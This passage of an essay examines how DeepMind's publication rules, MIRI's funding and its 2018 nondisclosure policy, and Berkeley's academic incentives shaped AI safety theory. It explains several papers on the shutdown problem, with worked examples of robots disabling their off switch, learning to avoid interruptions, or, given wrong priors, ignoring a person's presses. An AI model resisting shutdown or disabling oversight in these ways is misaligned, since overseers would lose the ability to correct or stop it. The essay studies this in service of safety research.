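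A six-month embargo matters more in machine learning than in slower fields. A paper ready in early May but held until November would miss that year's NeurIPS. In the earlier model of resubmission, each round of delay multiplied a paper's value by 0.9. Six months is about 1.3 of NeurIPS's twenty-week rounds, which reduces the value by 13%. If the researcher also expects a one-in-five chance that the company will block the paper, its expected value falls to about 70% of its original value.

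These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a researcher who cares about publishing now has a reason to avoid commercially sensitive subjects. That would make theory relatively more attractive, provided the company still pays people to do it. The press reports don't discuss this effect.

### Departures and a new head

DeepMind has since become less successful at recruiting. Zeki's figures for research and advanced-engineering staff, reported by Nolan, show that in the second quarter of 2023 the lab hired about twelve people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. DeepMind's share of the hires Zeki tracked in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

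Zeki's founder notes that this decline coincided with the tighter rules, but the rules probably explain only a small part of it. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and another 14% to OpenAI, and both companies also keep much of their research private. People who cared mainly about publishing would have had better places to go. Current and former staff mentioned large offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. The ratio can also fall because a company hires fewer people, even if no more people leave.

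In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff, put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Pichai and Hassabis praised the lab's research but announced no change to its publication rules.

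Staff disagree with Google about what the move means. Three engineers told Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. A theorist could still benefit little from that autonomy if the person who runs the research also has to deliver the next Gemini model on time.

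### What the rules mean for safety theory

The reported restrictions don't mention safety theory, and most causal incentive analysis seems to fall outside them. *Agent Incentives* contains no training method that a rival could copy and doesn't compare Gemini with other models. A similar paper written today might need more approvals than *Agent Incentives* did in 2021, but the reported reasons for an embargo wouldn't apply to it.

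Experimental safety research is much more commercially sensitive. A study that finds deceptive behaviour in Gemini reveals a weakness in Google's product, and a study of the same behaviour in a competitor's model might look hostile. Even a theoretical paper could have this problem if it included experiments to satisfy peer reviewers. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* tested language models, for instance, and a follow-up that tested Gemini might have to pass a stricter company review than its theorems alone would need.

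The company's priorities may affect theory more than its publication rules do. Product teams now have better access to resources than research teams, according to ITdaily. Theorists need little computing power, but they need time, and DeepMind has shown it will move accomplished researchers to other work. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report that in the year to July 2026 DeepMind reassigned most of the remaining scientists behind the original AlphaFold2 paper, some of them to Gemini. If it also reassigned the few people who work on causal incentives, there would be fewer papers on the subject even without an embargo.

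Safety researchers who left in 2026 gave other reasons for going. Alex Turner resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks (Nolan). Bilal Chughtai left in July and later warned that AI could kill everyone (Abraham and Kalia, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Josh Engels left soon afterwards for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. He said he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind but thought the stakes were too high to stay (The Indian Express, *‘We need more time’*, 2026). Researchers who leave over the danger of AI have little reason to discuss publication rules, so their silence is weak evidence that the rules did not affect safety work.

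In another dispute, some British employees found that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. An executive told staff on 30 October 2026 that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. The company has removed the lifelong restriction from contracts for new employees, but not from existing ones. The clause covers criticism of the company, not research papers as such. A former employee might still hesitate to publish an experiment that makes Gemini look unsafe, but probably not a theorem about influence diagrams.

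## MIRI: research without academic incentives

Until late 2018, MIRI's researchers could submit papers to any conference, but their employer gave them little reason to. They weren't working towards a degree or a professorship, and donors paid them to study problems that few universities had taken up.

### Hiring, pay and supervision

Applicants to MIRI didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any earlier research, according to its executive director, Soares (2018). They had to be about as capable as a very good Google programmer and to think naturally in mathematics or code. Previously, MIRI had mostly looked for an unusual kind of mathematician whose taste in problems closely matched its own. It got to know candidates at workshops of four and a half days and at a summer programme that took 30 fellows in 2018.

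In an online question-and-answer session, MIRI (2016) compared its permanent research fellows to faculty and its assistant fellows, who had one- or two-year posts, to postdoctoral researchers. Staff typically worked 40 to 50 hours a week, but the chief operating officer said he paid little attention to researchers' recorded hours and preferred to look at how much they got done and how they were feeling. Scott Garrabrant had thought of MIRI's best-known recent result on his walk to work.

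MIRI spent about $2 million a year at the time. Blake Borgeson, a donor, had just given $300,000, according to MIRI (2016), and he later joined the board and helped recruit technical staff. Soares told applicants that MIRI could usually pay what they needed and that they would never have to write a grant proposal. Senior staff did much of the fundraising. Soares said he would stop spending extra time on it if MIRI had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves.

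Most donors couldn't follow the mathematics. When someone asked how a person with college-level mathematics should judge the work, a MIRI employee suggested gathering many pieces of indirect evidence, such as Stuart Russell's interest in similar problems, outside reviewers' opinions of particular results, and a paper at the UAI conference. Conference acceptances could therefore help donors judge MIRI's work, even though MIRI didn't count them.

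### What a conference paper cost

Soares wanted a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year, with which MIRI expected to employ 13 to 17 researchers and their support staff. That is about $235,000 a year for each researcher, or $4,500 a week.

Suppose one researcher takes six weeks to turn a finished result into a conference paper, and two more weeks to revise it after each rejection. If the paper has a 25% chance of acceptance each time and its author gives up after three attempts, it will need 2.3 submissions and 8.6 weeks on average. At the 58% overall chance of success calculated earlier, each accepted paper takes about 15 weeks of work, which costs $67,000. A group of 15 researchers that wanted ten such papers a year would lose the equivalent of three people to writing and revising. Both durations are guesses, but even half as much work would be a noticeable expense for a group this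 small.

A MIRI researcher with a permanent post gained much less from spending weeks preparing a paper for peer review than a doctoral student, who gets a thesis chapter and a better chance of a job. Interested readers could usually read the paper already, because MIRI put technical reports on its website. MIRI's revision history shows that Soares posted *The Value Learning Problem* in January 2015 and edited it in March 2016 for a workshop on ethics at the IJCAI conference. Garrabrant and five co-authors posted another report in October 2015 and edited it eight months later for a small conference on artificial general intelligence. These gaps suggest that publication was an afterthought, though we can't infer from them how many hours the editing took.

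Asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of 2016, Soares replied that it had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. He included the time spent on "Logical Induction", the paper on Garrabrant's result, though few doctoral advisers would call time spent on their student's best paper a mistake. Soares thought it was important to get that paper right, but that MIRI could have written less and finished sooner.

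### Reviewers working for a donor

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering giving MIRI a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, so they organised their own review. They asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, and received five.

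Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions. MIRI's work got much more attention than a conference gives a paper, but the review was not blind, and Christiano had worked with MIRI before.

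On their forms, reviewers also judged how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, which conference reviewers are seldom asked to do. This judgment was flattering for a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is acceptable. If the new version must do the same for its own successor, the program has to reason about proofs made by a system much like itself. Gödel showed that a consistent logic of the usual strength can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply assume that whatever such a system proves is true.

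Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a tower of systems in HOL, a logic that mathematicians and programmers use for computer-checked proofs. Each level assumes the existence of one more extremely large set than the level below. If a system with n of these sets can prove a statement, a system with n + 1 can conclude that the statement is true. The tower can be as tall as the user likes, but each time a system replaces itself, it uses up a level.

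The outside reviewer, whose report is in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The programming would have taken someone with that background less than a year. The reviewer called the result an important milestone but wanted to see it used on actual self-updating software. The paper had already appeared at a conference on theorem proving.

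One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought this work was the most impressive they knew of from MIRI, but less promising than most safety research. The adviser expected future AI to rely on heuristics and use logic only as an occasional tool, so the obstacle that Gödel discovered would probably never come up. The other adviser was also sceptical but considered the work about as promising as other safety proposals. A conference acceptance could not have settled this disagreement, because the theorem-proving experts could not say what advanced AI would look like.

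The reviewers were less impressed by the rest. Two of the papers, both led by Garrabrant, dealt with probabilities for mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. One gave a method for keeping these probabilities logically consistent, so that two claims that can't both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other gave a method for making the probabilities reflect observed patterns. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 3 as a 5.

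One reviewer complained that the logical method takes exponential time because it searches through all possible proofs, and wanted natural examples in which it did better than earlier methods, much as a NIPS reviewer had wanted an earlier example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A second reviewer of MIRI's work called its researchers smart but said they had "no real computer science sensibilities", while admitting to not having read the papers carefully.

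Soares (2016) agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that examples were missing. He was untroubled by the exponential running time, because the best existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all. He also agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the incompatibility between the simplest way to respect logic and the simplest way to respect patterns. Garrabrant and his colleagues had since found a method, logical induction, that respects both. Open Philanthropy's fifth item was an early version of it, but MIRI had asked for confidentiality and only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented.

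Overall, Open Philanthropy judged the work to be technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from the HOL paper. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought such a student would have been substantially more productive with supervision, which MIRI's researchers lacked and Hadfield-Menell got from Russell, Abbeel and Dragan. The comparison may be unfair, because MIRI was trying to define a new subject and a supervisor can help more when a student is extending an old one.

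Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. Around the same time, it gave CHAI about $1.1 million a year for five years. MIRI's grant was partly meant to reward it for writing in depth about the problem of giving machines the right goals as early as 2001, and to compensate senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its verdict on MIRI's research, because so few people were qualified to assess it.

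### One favourable expert

MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, the unfavourable reviews were weak evidence against the research, but hardly anyone outside MIRI could tell whether the research was any good.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) obtained a very positive review of "Logical Induction" from an outside machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It then recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Its advisers remained sceptical on balance, but the review made it much easier for Open Philanthropy to believe that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

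Besides the review, Open Philanthropy had another reason for the larger grant. It had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It also said it wouldn't normally give a group so much because of one review. Even so, this reviewer probably influenced MIRI's future more than any conference reviewer could have. A conference would have sent the paper to three or four people, and a single enthusiast might have been overruled. A donor looking for a small chance of a very large benefit has good reason to give that enthusiast more weight.

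According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy didn't want to provide more than half of MIRI's funding, so MIRI still had to convince other donors.

### The decision to stop publishing by default

In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would release a new result only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios called the policy the most extreme response it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it useful that somebody had tried this, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

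Soares put off publication partly because he thought MIRI would reach important insights sooner if it concentrated on research and left the explaining for later. He compared its current ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Most scientists lost nothing by waiting for the equations. But the analogy is awkward because Maxwell worked them out by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes to himself, someone on his own staff would have had to derive the equations.

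Soares also argued that an audience changes how researchers think. He wrote that they spend a surprising amount of effort imagining how their work will look to others, and notice this only after some time in a closed room where everyone has promised to keep the conversation private. An early idea may be little more than an intuition, and a researcher who has to defend it at once may drop it or translate it into terms that others already use. MIRI had started telling its staff to worry less about broad appeal even in their public work. However, Soares did not consider the gain in focus a major reason for privacy by itself.

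Soares complained in a footnote that he knew of no AI venue that would take a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now slightly less confused. Such an insight tends to sound obvious once stated, which makes it hard to present as an impressive result. He valued logical induction less for any theorem or algorithm than for the change in what people could write down. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could have given any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. He added that the papers he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what had confused him, and apologised.

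He was right that reviewers don't reward this kind of progress directly, but venues do sometimes accept it. CIRL's main contribution was a definition, and *Discovering Agents* offered a new account of what an agent is. Both also contained formal results that a reviewer could check. MIRI could have presented more of its work this way, though doing so would have taken the extra weeks and might have made it less clear why the question mattered.

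MIRI also adopted the policy because it feared that a better understanding of how to control AI might help people build more powerful AI. Its researchers reported that they avoided some lines of thought because they would first have to work out whether the ideas were safe to share. Guaranteed acceptance at conferences would not have removed this worry, so academic incentives alone can't explain MIRI's silence after 2018.

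Soares listed the costs himself:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers and to try them out in collaborations.
- Other researchers would make slower progress without its insights.
- Visitors and scholars elsewhere would give it less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would cause social friction and administrative work.

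He expected the policy's drawbacks to be substantial overall. MIRI would work hard to limit the damage to recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, since few of them used MIRI's ideas. He expected the other drawbacks to take full effect, and they were also why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. It could do so in 2018 partly because money was less of a constraint. Much of that money came from the grant that followed the favourable review of "Logical Induction", MIRI's most successful attempt to explain its work.

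### Donors who cannot read the work

Larks had to assess MIRI for donors a few weeks later and found the new policy awkward. Donors who fund anyone claiming to do important secret work invite charlatans, but refusing to fund such work puts pressure on honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to get money. A group may also stay silent because it has found nothing worth publishing, or because its members enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets, rather than out of caution.

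The policy removes information that donors could use to judge whether a group is productive. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. A productive group has an 80% chance of publishing something good in a given year, and an unproductive one has a 20% chance. A good publication raises the donor's estimate to 86%, and a year without one lowers it to 27%. If the group keeps everything private, it publishes nothing whether or not it is productive, so the estimate stays at 60% however many years pass.

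Larks considered letting large donors read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones, but saw no sign that MIRI was doing this. Larks also considered funding only people whose honesty the donor could fully trust, but doubted that MIRI or many other organisations met that standard.

Open Philanthropy still increased its support. The yearly figures below come from simple division, and the 2019 grant was in addition to the one from 2017.

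| Year | Grant | Per year | What Open Philanthropy gave as the basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5 million | Its own review, plus MIRI's earlier contributions |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million | Largely the expert review of "Logical Induction" |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1.3 million | A committee's combined judgment |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $3.9 million | A committee's combined judgment |

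In its account of the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the advantages and disadvantages much as before, and that its committee for effective altruism support had set the amount. It didn't mention any new technical review or any review of unpublished results. It explained the 2020 grant in almost the same words. The committee may have known more than it wrote down, but a smaller donor who wanted someone to vouch for the secret research would have learned little from either page.

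MIRI (2020) said that the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 one would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year. About $1.5 million of the new grant came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who gave through Open Philanthropy. Without his share, the grants would cover close to half. MIRI had more than tripled its budget since 2016. These figures don't show the loss of funding that Soares feared, although MIRI might have raised more if it had kept publishing.

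### Freedom and the missing critics

Logical induction is the best argument for MIRI's arrangement. It grew out of two papers that reviewers found unimpressive and that even Soares didn't think much of separately. A student with three years left and many lukewarm reviews would have been wise to change topic. Garrabrant could carry on, and an expert respected across the field admired the result. If everyone in AI safety had needed conference papers, probably nobody would have spent years on this problem. Open Philanthropy argued similarly in 2016 that MIRI's work was worth some support because traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it.

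But it matters that the expert could read the paper. MIRI had written up logical induction at length, which Soares thought had taken too long. The reviewers in 2016 could also read the work they criticised. They pointed out missing examples, and one corrected a claim Soares had made about probability theory. He accepted the correction. This feedback required readers who didn't already share MIRI's intuitions, but it didn't require a conference. Under the 2018 policy, most of the new work had no such readers.

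Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had little contact with academia and almost no practical experience of machine learning. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the safety problem, or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If that is right, MIRI was lowering reviewers' opinions of a subject that Russell's reputation had made more respectable.

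A group following a mistaken intuition will find it hard to notice from the inside. For that reason, MIRI needed a handful of well-informed sceptics more than it needed conference acceptances, and it had them in 2016. Its defenders could reply that outside critics had been of limited use, because Soares often met people who had read the papers and badly misunderstood their purpose, and correcting them took time. This is a fair point about the average reader, but a weaker argument for having almost no outside readers.

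### What became of the theorists

Some of MIRI's researchers moved to universities. Andrew Critch went to CHAI, and Ryan Carey began his doctorate at Oxford, where publications counted again. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the undisclosed research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it made public communication and policy its priorities, and its agent foundations team left. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose ideas had helped start the undisclosed research, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, a book for general readers that calls for halting the development of superhuman AI.

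## The same problem from different institutions

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers at MIRI, DeepMind and Berkeley each worked on whether a machine would let people switch it off. MIRI's paper appeared at a workshop, DeepMind's at a specialist conference and Berkeley's in the main track of IJCAI. Comparing the papers keeps the subject roughly constant, but the groups defined the problem differently, and this may have affected where they published as much as their institutions did.

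In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, because a machine that is off can't achieve anything. Russell's version was that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Others thought a machine would have no reason to resist unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues complained in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that both sides had relied largely on informal arguments. Each of the three papers offered a mathematical model instead.

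### Indifference and interruption

Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote *Corrigibility* with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. They started with a machine that has a fixed utility function, a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome. They wanted to alter the function so that the machine would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before.

*Corrigibility*, presented at a workshop of the AAAI conference in 2015, defined the problem of a machine that resists being switched off and showed that an obvious solution fell short. If a robot scores 10 points for finishing a job and nothing if someone switches it off first, it will disable the switch if it can. Its designers could award it points for being shut down, but 9 points would leave it with a reason to resist, and 11 would give it a reason to provoke a shutdown. With exactly 10 points it has no preference,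 so it also has no reason to repair a broken switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the robot becomes at best indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

Armstrong then worked on a related problem with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, they considered a machine that learns from experience and might learn to avoid interruptions. They modelled an interruption as a forced change in the machine's behaviour, and asked whether the machine could still learn what earns the most reward.

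For example, a cleaning robot can earn 10 points in the hallway or 8 in the kitchen. Half the time, people turn it back at the hallway door and it earns nothing. On-policy learning methods estimate a choice's value from what the robot actually does next. They would value the hallway at 5, so the robot would learn to prefer the kitchen, where nobody interrupts it. Off-policy methods can estimate the hallway's value from the best action available at the door, which is to go in. They would keep its value at 10, and the robot would continue to go where people can interrupt it.

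Orseau and Armstrong showed that off-policy methods can learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided interruptions are not too frequent, since a robot that people always turned back would never discover what the hallway is worth. UAI, the conference on uncertainty in AI, published the paper in 2016.

Armstrong co-authored both papers, so neither his ability nor Oxford's reputation can easily explain why only the later one reached a conference. He had different co-authors on the later paper, but the mathematics was also different. *Safely Interruptible Agents* proved a positive result about algorithms that many reviewers already used.

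### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot an incentive to keep its off switch working. As in CIRL, their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take an action immediately, bypassing the switch; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. The person knows which value is correct and allows the action only if it is good for her.

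| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because the person stops the action exactly when it would harm her. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action and E an average over the robot's beliefs, the advantage of waiting is

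Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

In the example, this is 8 − 4 = 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The paper compares this result to a familiar theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. In this case, the information is the person's decision.

The robot must believe that the person presses the switch for a reason. If lightning triggered the switch half of the time, waiting would be worth half of 4, or 2, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that treats the person's presses as equally random never strictly prefers to wait. The paper uses this result to connect its model to the indifference in *Corrigibility*.

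The person may also make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting in the example is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if she errs less than a third of the time. The same calculation for other beliefs shows that the more confident the robot is, the less often she can err before waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Highest error rate at which it will wait |
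|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 98% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more favourable model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They agreed that a robot shouldn't always wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, because the car has better information than the toddler about what it should do.

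Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely uncertain. In the paper's simulation, a robot received noisy information about each customer's preferences, and its average usefulness peaked when it was exactly as uncertain as that information warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

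The authors also admitted that the game leaves the robot no other way to learn what the person wants. Suppose the robot in the example could disable the switch and then run a test that showed whether the action was good. It would get the full 8 without her, and it would prefer the test if she sometimes made mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a page on a closely related difficulty, "Problem of fully updated deference", from Arbital, a website Yudkowsky wrote for. Academic researchers found and used the page even though no journal or conference had published it.

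### How the game reached a main track

All four authors worked at Berkeley, and Abbeel also had posts at OpenAI and a nearby computer science institute. CHAI opened too late to produce CIRL, but it helped fund this paper. Other funders included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, a Berkeley centre for research on self-driving cars and the National Science Foundation, which also gave Hadfield-Menell a graduate fellowship.

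MIRI knew about the work. Its website hosts Hadfield-Menell's talk *The Off Switch*, which distinguishes ordinary engineering obstacles to shutting down a machine, such as cost, from the extraordinary obstacle that the machine may act to prevent it. Timelines dates the preprint to 24 November 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a paper of the same title in an AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society on 4 February 2017, and published it in IJCAI's main track later that year, at eight pages.

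Berkeley's paper and MIRI's both appeared at AAAI workshops, two years apart, but only Berkeley's later appeared in a main conference track. The Berkeley group had a student who needed publications and three advisers who knew how to get them. It also had a positive theorem and a simple example, whereas MIRI would have had to persuade reviewers that a failed solution deserved an eight-page paper.

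Filan (2021) interviewed Hadfield-Menell about assistance games just before Hadfield-Menell joined MIT, and this paper was one of the three they discussed. Publishing it probably mattered far more to him than publishing *Corrigibility* a second time would have mattered to Soares, who already ran MIRI.

Outsiders soon criticised the mathematics. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original paper relied on unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes to calculate the robot's best action when the person is fallible. They allowed any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Their result does seem much more general, as they claimed, but IJCAI had already accepted the simpler version, which is easier to explain.

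The institutions were also connected. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* had five authors from Linköping University and the Australian National University, including Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. An Australian research grant partly funded them, but the paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local meetings that MIRI supported.

### A critic at MIRI

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, written at MIRI, responded directly to the Berkeley group. He argued that a robot's uncertainty about human values doesn't guarantee that it will accept shutdown, because its designers may have given it the wrong range of possibilities.

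Suppose that in the off-switch game the action is really worth −20, but the designers overlooked this and programmed the robot to believe that it is worth either 5 or 10, with equal probability, for an average of 7.5. If the robot thinks the person presses the switch by mistake 1% of the time, waiting is worth 0.99 × 7.5, or about 7.4, so it disables the switch. If it waits and she presses the switch, it concludes that her hand slipped. No number of presses can convince it that the action is worth −20, because Bayesian updating multiplies the probability it already gives each value, and it gave −20 a probability of zero.

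Carey was also answering *Should Robots be Obedient?* by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, which Timelines dates to May 2017. His examples are worrying to the extent that designers are likely to misjudge which values a person might have. A robot that gives the truth even a small probability would learn a lot from a person who rarely errs. Carey's defenders could reply that human values are complicated enough for designers to leave something out.

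He was the sole author and presented it in 2018 at a conference with almost the same name as the workshop where the Berkeley group had presented its game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cites him alongside the original game, so his criticism became part of the academic literature. Using the Berkeley group's own model probably helped, because it gave reviewers something familiar to check.

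### MIRI's theorems at conferences

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* addressed a problem that game theorists knew about before MIRI took it up. Someone who learns by updating probabilities must give the truth some probability at the start. In a game, the truth includes the opponent's strategy. If the opponent is also a learner, that strategy depends on the opponent's beliefs about the first player, and so on.

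Suppose two players each consider every strategy on some list and work out the best response to the whole list. This calculation may be more complicated than any strategy on the list, in which case neither player has considered what the other will actually do. Adding the new strategies doesn't help, because the best response to the longer list may again be missing from it.

Jan Leike, of the Australian National University, and MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein found a set of strategies that includes the best responses to the strategies in it. They imagined a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. UAI published the paper in 2016, along with *Safely Interruptible Agents*, so DeepMind's greater standing in machine learning evidently didn't get that paper into a better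 venue.

Garrabrant and his colleagues presented a shorter version of *Logical Induction*, called *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at TARK, the conference on rationality and knowledge, in 2017. They treated the probability of an unproved mathematical claim as the market price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim turns out to be true. The prices are reasonable if no trader using a strategy that can be computed fairly quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

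Suppose the market always charges 0.20 for the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. A trader can sell a ticket for each new digit. If about one ticket in ten pays out, the trader makes 0.10 per ticket on average, and can do so indefinitely. Prices that satisfy the criterion must therefore eventually move to about 0.10. For the same reason, the criterion rules out persistent logical mistakes, such as charging so much for two incompatible claims that a trader profits by selling both.

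The paper was more than a small addition to an existing framework, and it had no senior professor as an author. But TARK's reviewers were used to questions about what an ideal reasoner should believe, so they were a better audience for it than most machine-learning researchers. The DeepMind group later published there too.

### The same decision theory with and without a philosopher

The closest match is between two papers on decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares posted *Functional Decision Theory* in 2017, and it remained a preprint. Soares and the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein defended the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which was available as a preprint by 2017 and appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

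The later publication's title refers to an old puzzle. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in the city where Death predicts he will be. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Suppose Death predicts correctly 90% of the time, survival is worth 100 and travelling subtracts 1.

Under causal decision theory, one of the two leading theories of decision in philosophy, the man should consider only what his action will cause. Death has already made the prediction, so the journey can't change it. If he expects to stay, Death is probably waiting in Damascus. Going to Aleppo then looks worth 90 − 1, or 89, while staying looks worth only 10. But once he decides to travel, Death is probably in Aleppo, and staying looks worth 90. He can't settle on either plan without wanting to change it.

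Under functional decision theory, he considers what would follow if his way of deciding produced each answer. Death's prediction depends on that same way of deciding, so the man's chance of survival is 10% whether he stays or travels. That chance is worth 10, but travelling leaves only 9 after he pays for the journey, so he should stay.

Philosophers had discussed such puzzles for decades, so Levinstein's name alone can't have made the topic respectable. He may have contributed knowledge of their debates and of what a journal would accept. *Cheating Death in Damascus* begins with counterexamples to the two leading theories, so readers see why a new one might be needed before it is introduced. *Functional Decision Theory* has more on the new theory itself. An academic philosopher also had more to gain from a journal article than MIRI did, and so had a good reason to spend three years getting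 one published.

We can't attribute the whole difference to him, because the papers also differ in length and emphasis, and the published versions don't show who wrote what. But the pair does show that a general prejudice against the theory didn't keep *Functional Decision Theory* out of the journals.

### Nine papers, or rather eight

The table brings together the off-switch papers and the work linked to MIRI.

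| Paper | Authors' institutions | Where it appeared | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | MIRI, Oxford | AAAI workshop, 2015 | Defines the shutdown problem and finds indifference inadequate |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | DeepMind, Oxford | UAI, 2016 | Some learning methods are unaffected by interruptions |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | Berkeley | AAAI workshop, then IJCAI main track, 2017 | An uncertain robot has reason to accept shutdown |
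| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | MIRI, Australian National University | UAI, 2016 | Learners can consider each other's actual strategies |
| *Logical Induction* | MIRI | TARK, 2017 | A criterion for probabilities of unproved claims |
| *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* | MIRI | Conference on AI, ethics and society, 2018 | A robot with the wrong beliefs may resist shutdown |
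| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | MIRI, academic philosophy | *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Defends functional decision theory |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | MIRI | Preprint, 2017 | Sets out the same theory at length |

None of the eight papers appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, even though two came from Berkeley and DeepMind. CIRL's publication at NeurIPS was unusual for Russell's group as well as for the field. The table can't be used to calculate MIRI's acceptance rate, since its four MIRI papers were selected because a conference or journal had accepted them.

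The ninth paper, Wängberg and colleagues' new analysis of the off-switch game, is missing because MIRI only supported the workshop it came from.

### What a larger count can show

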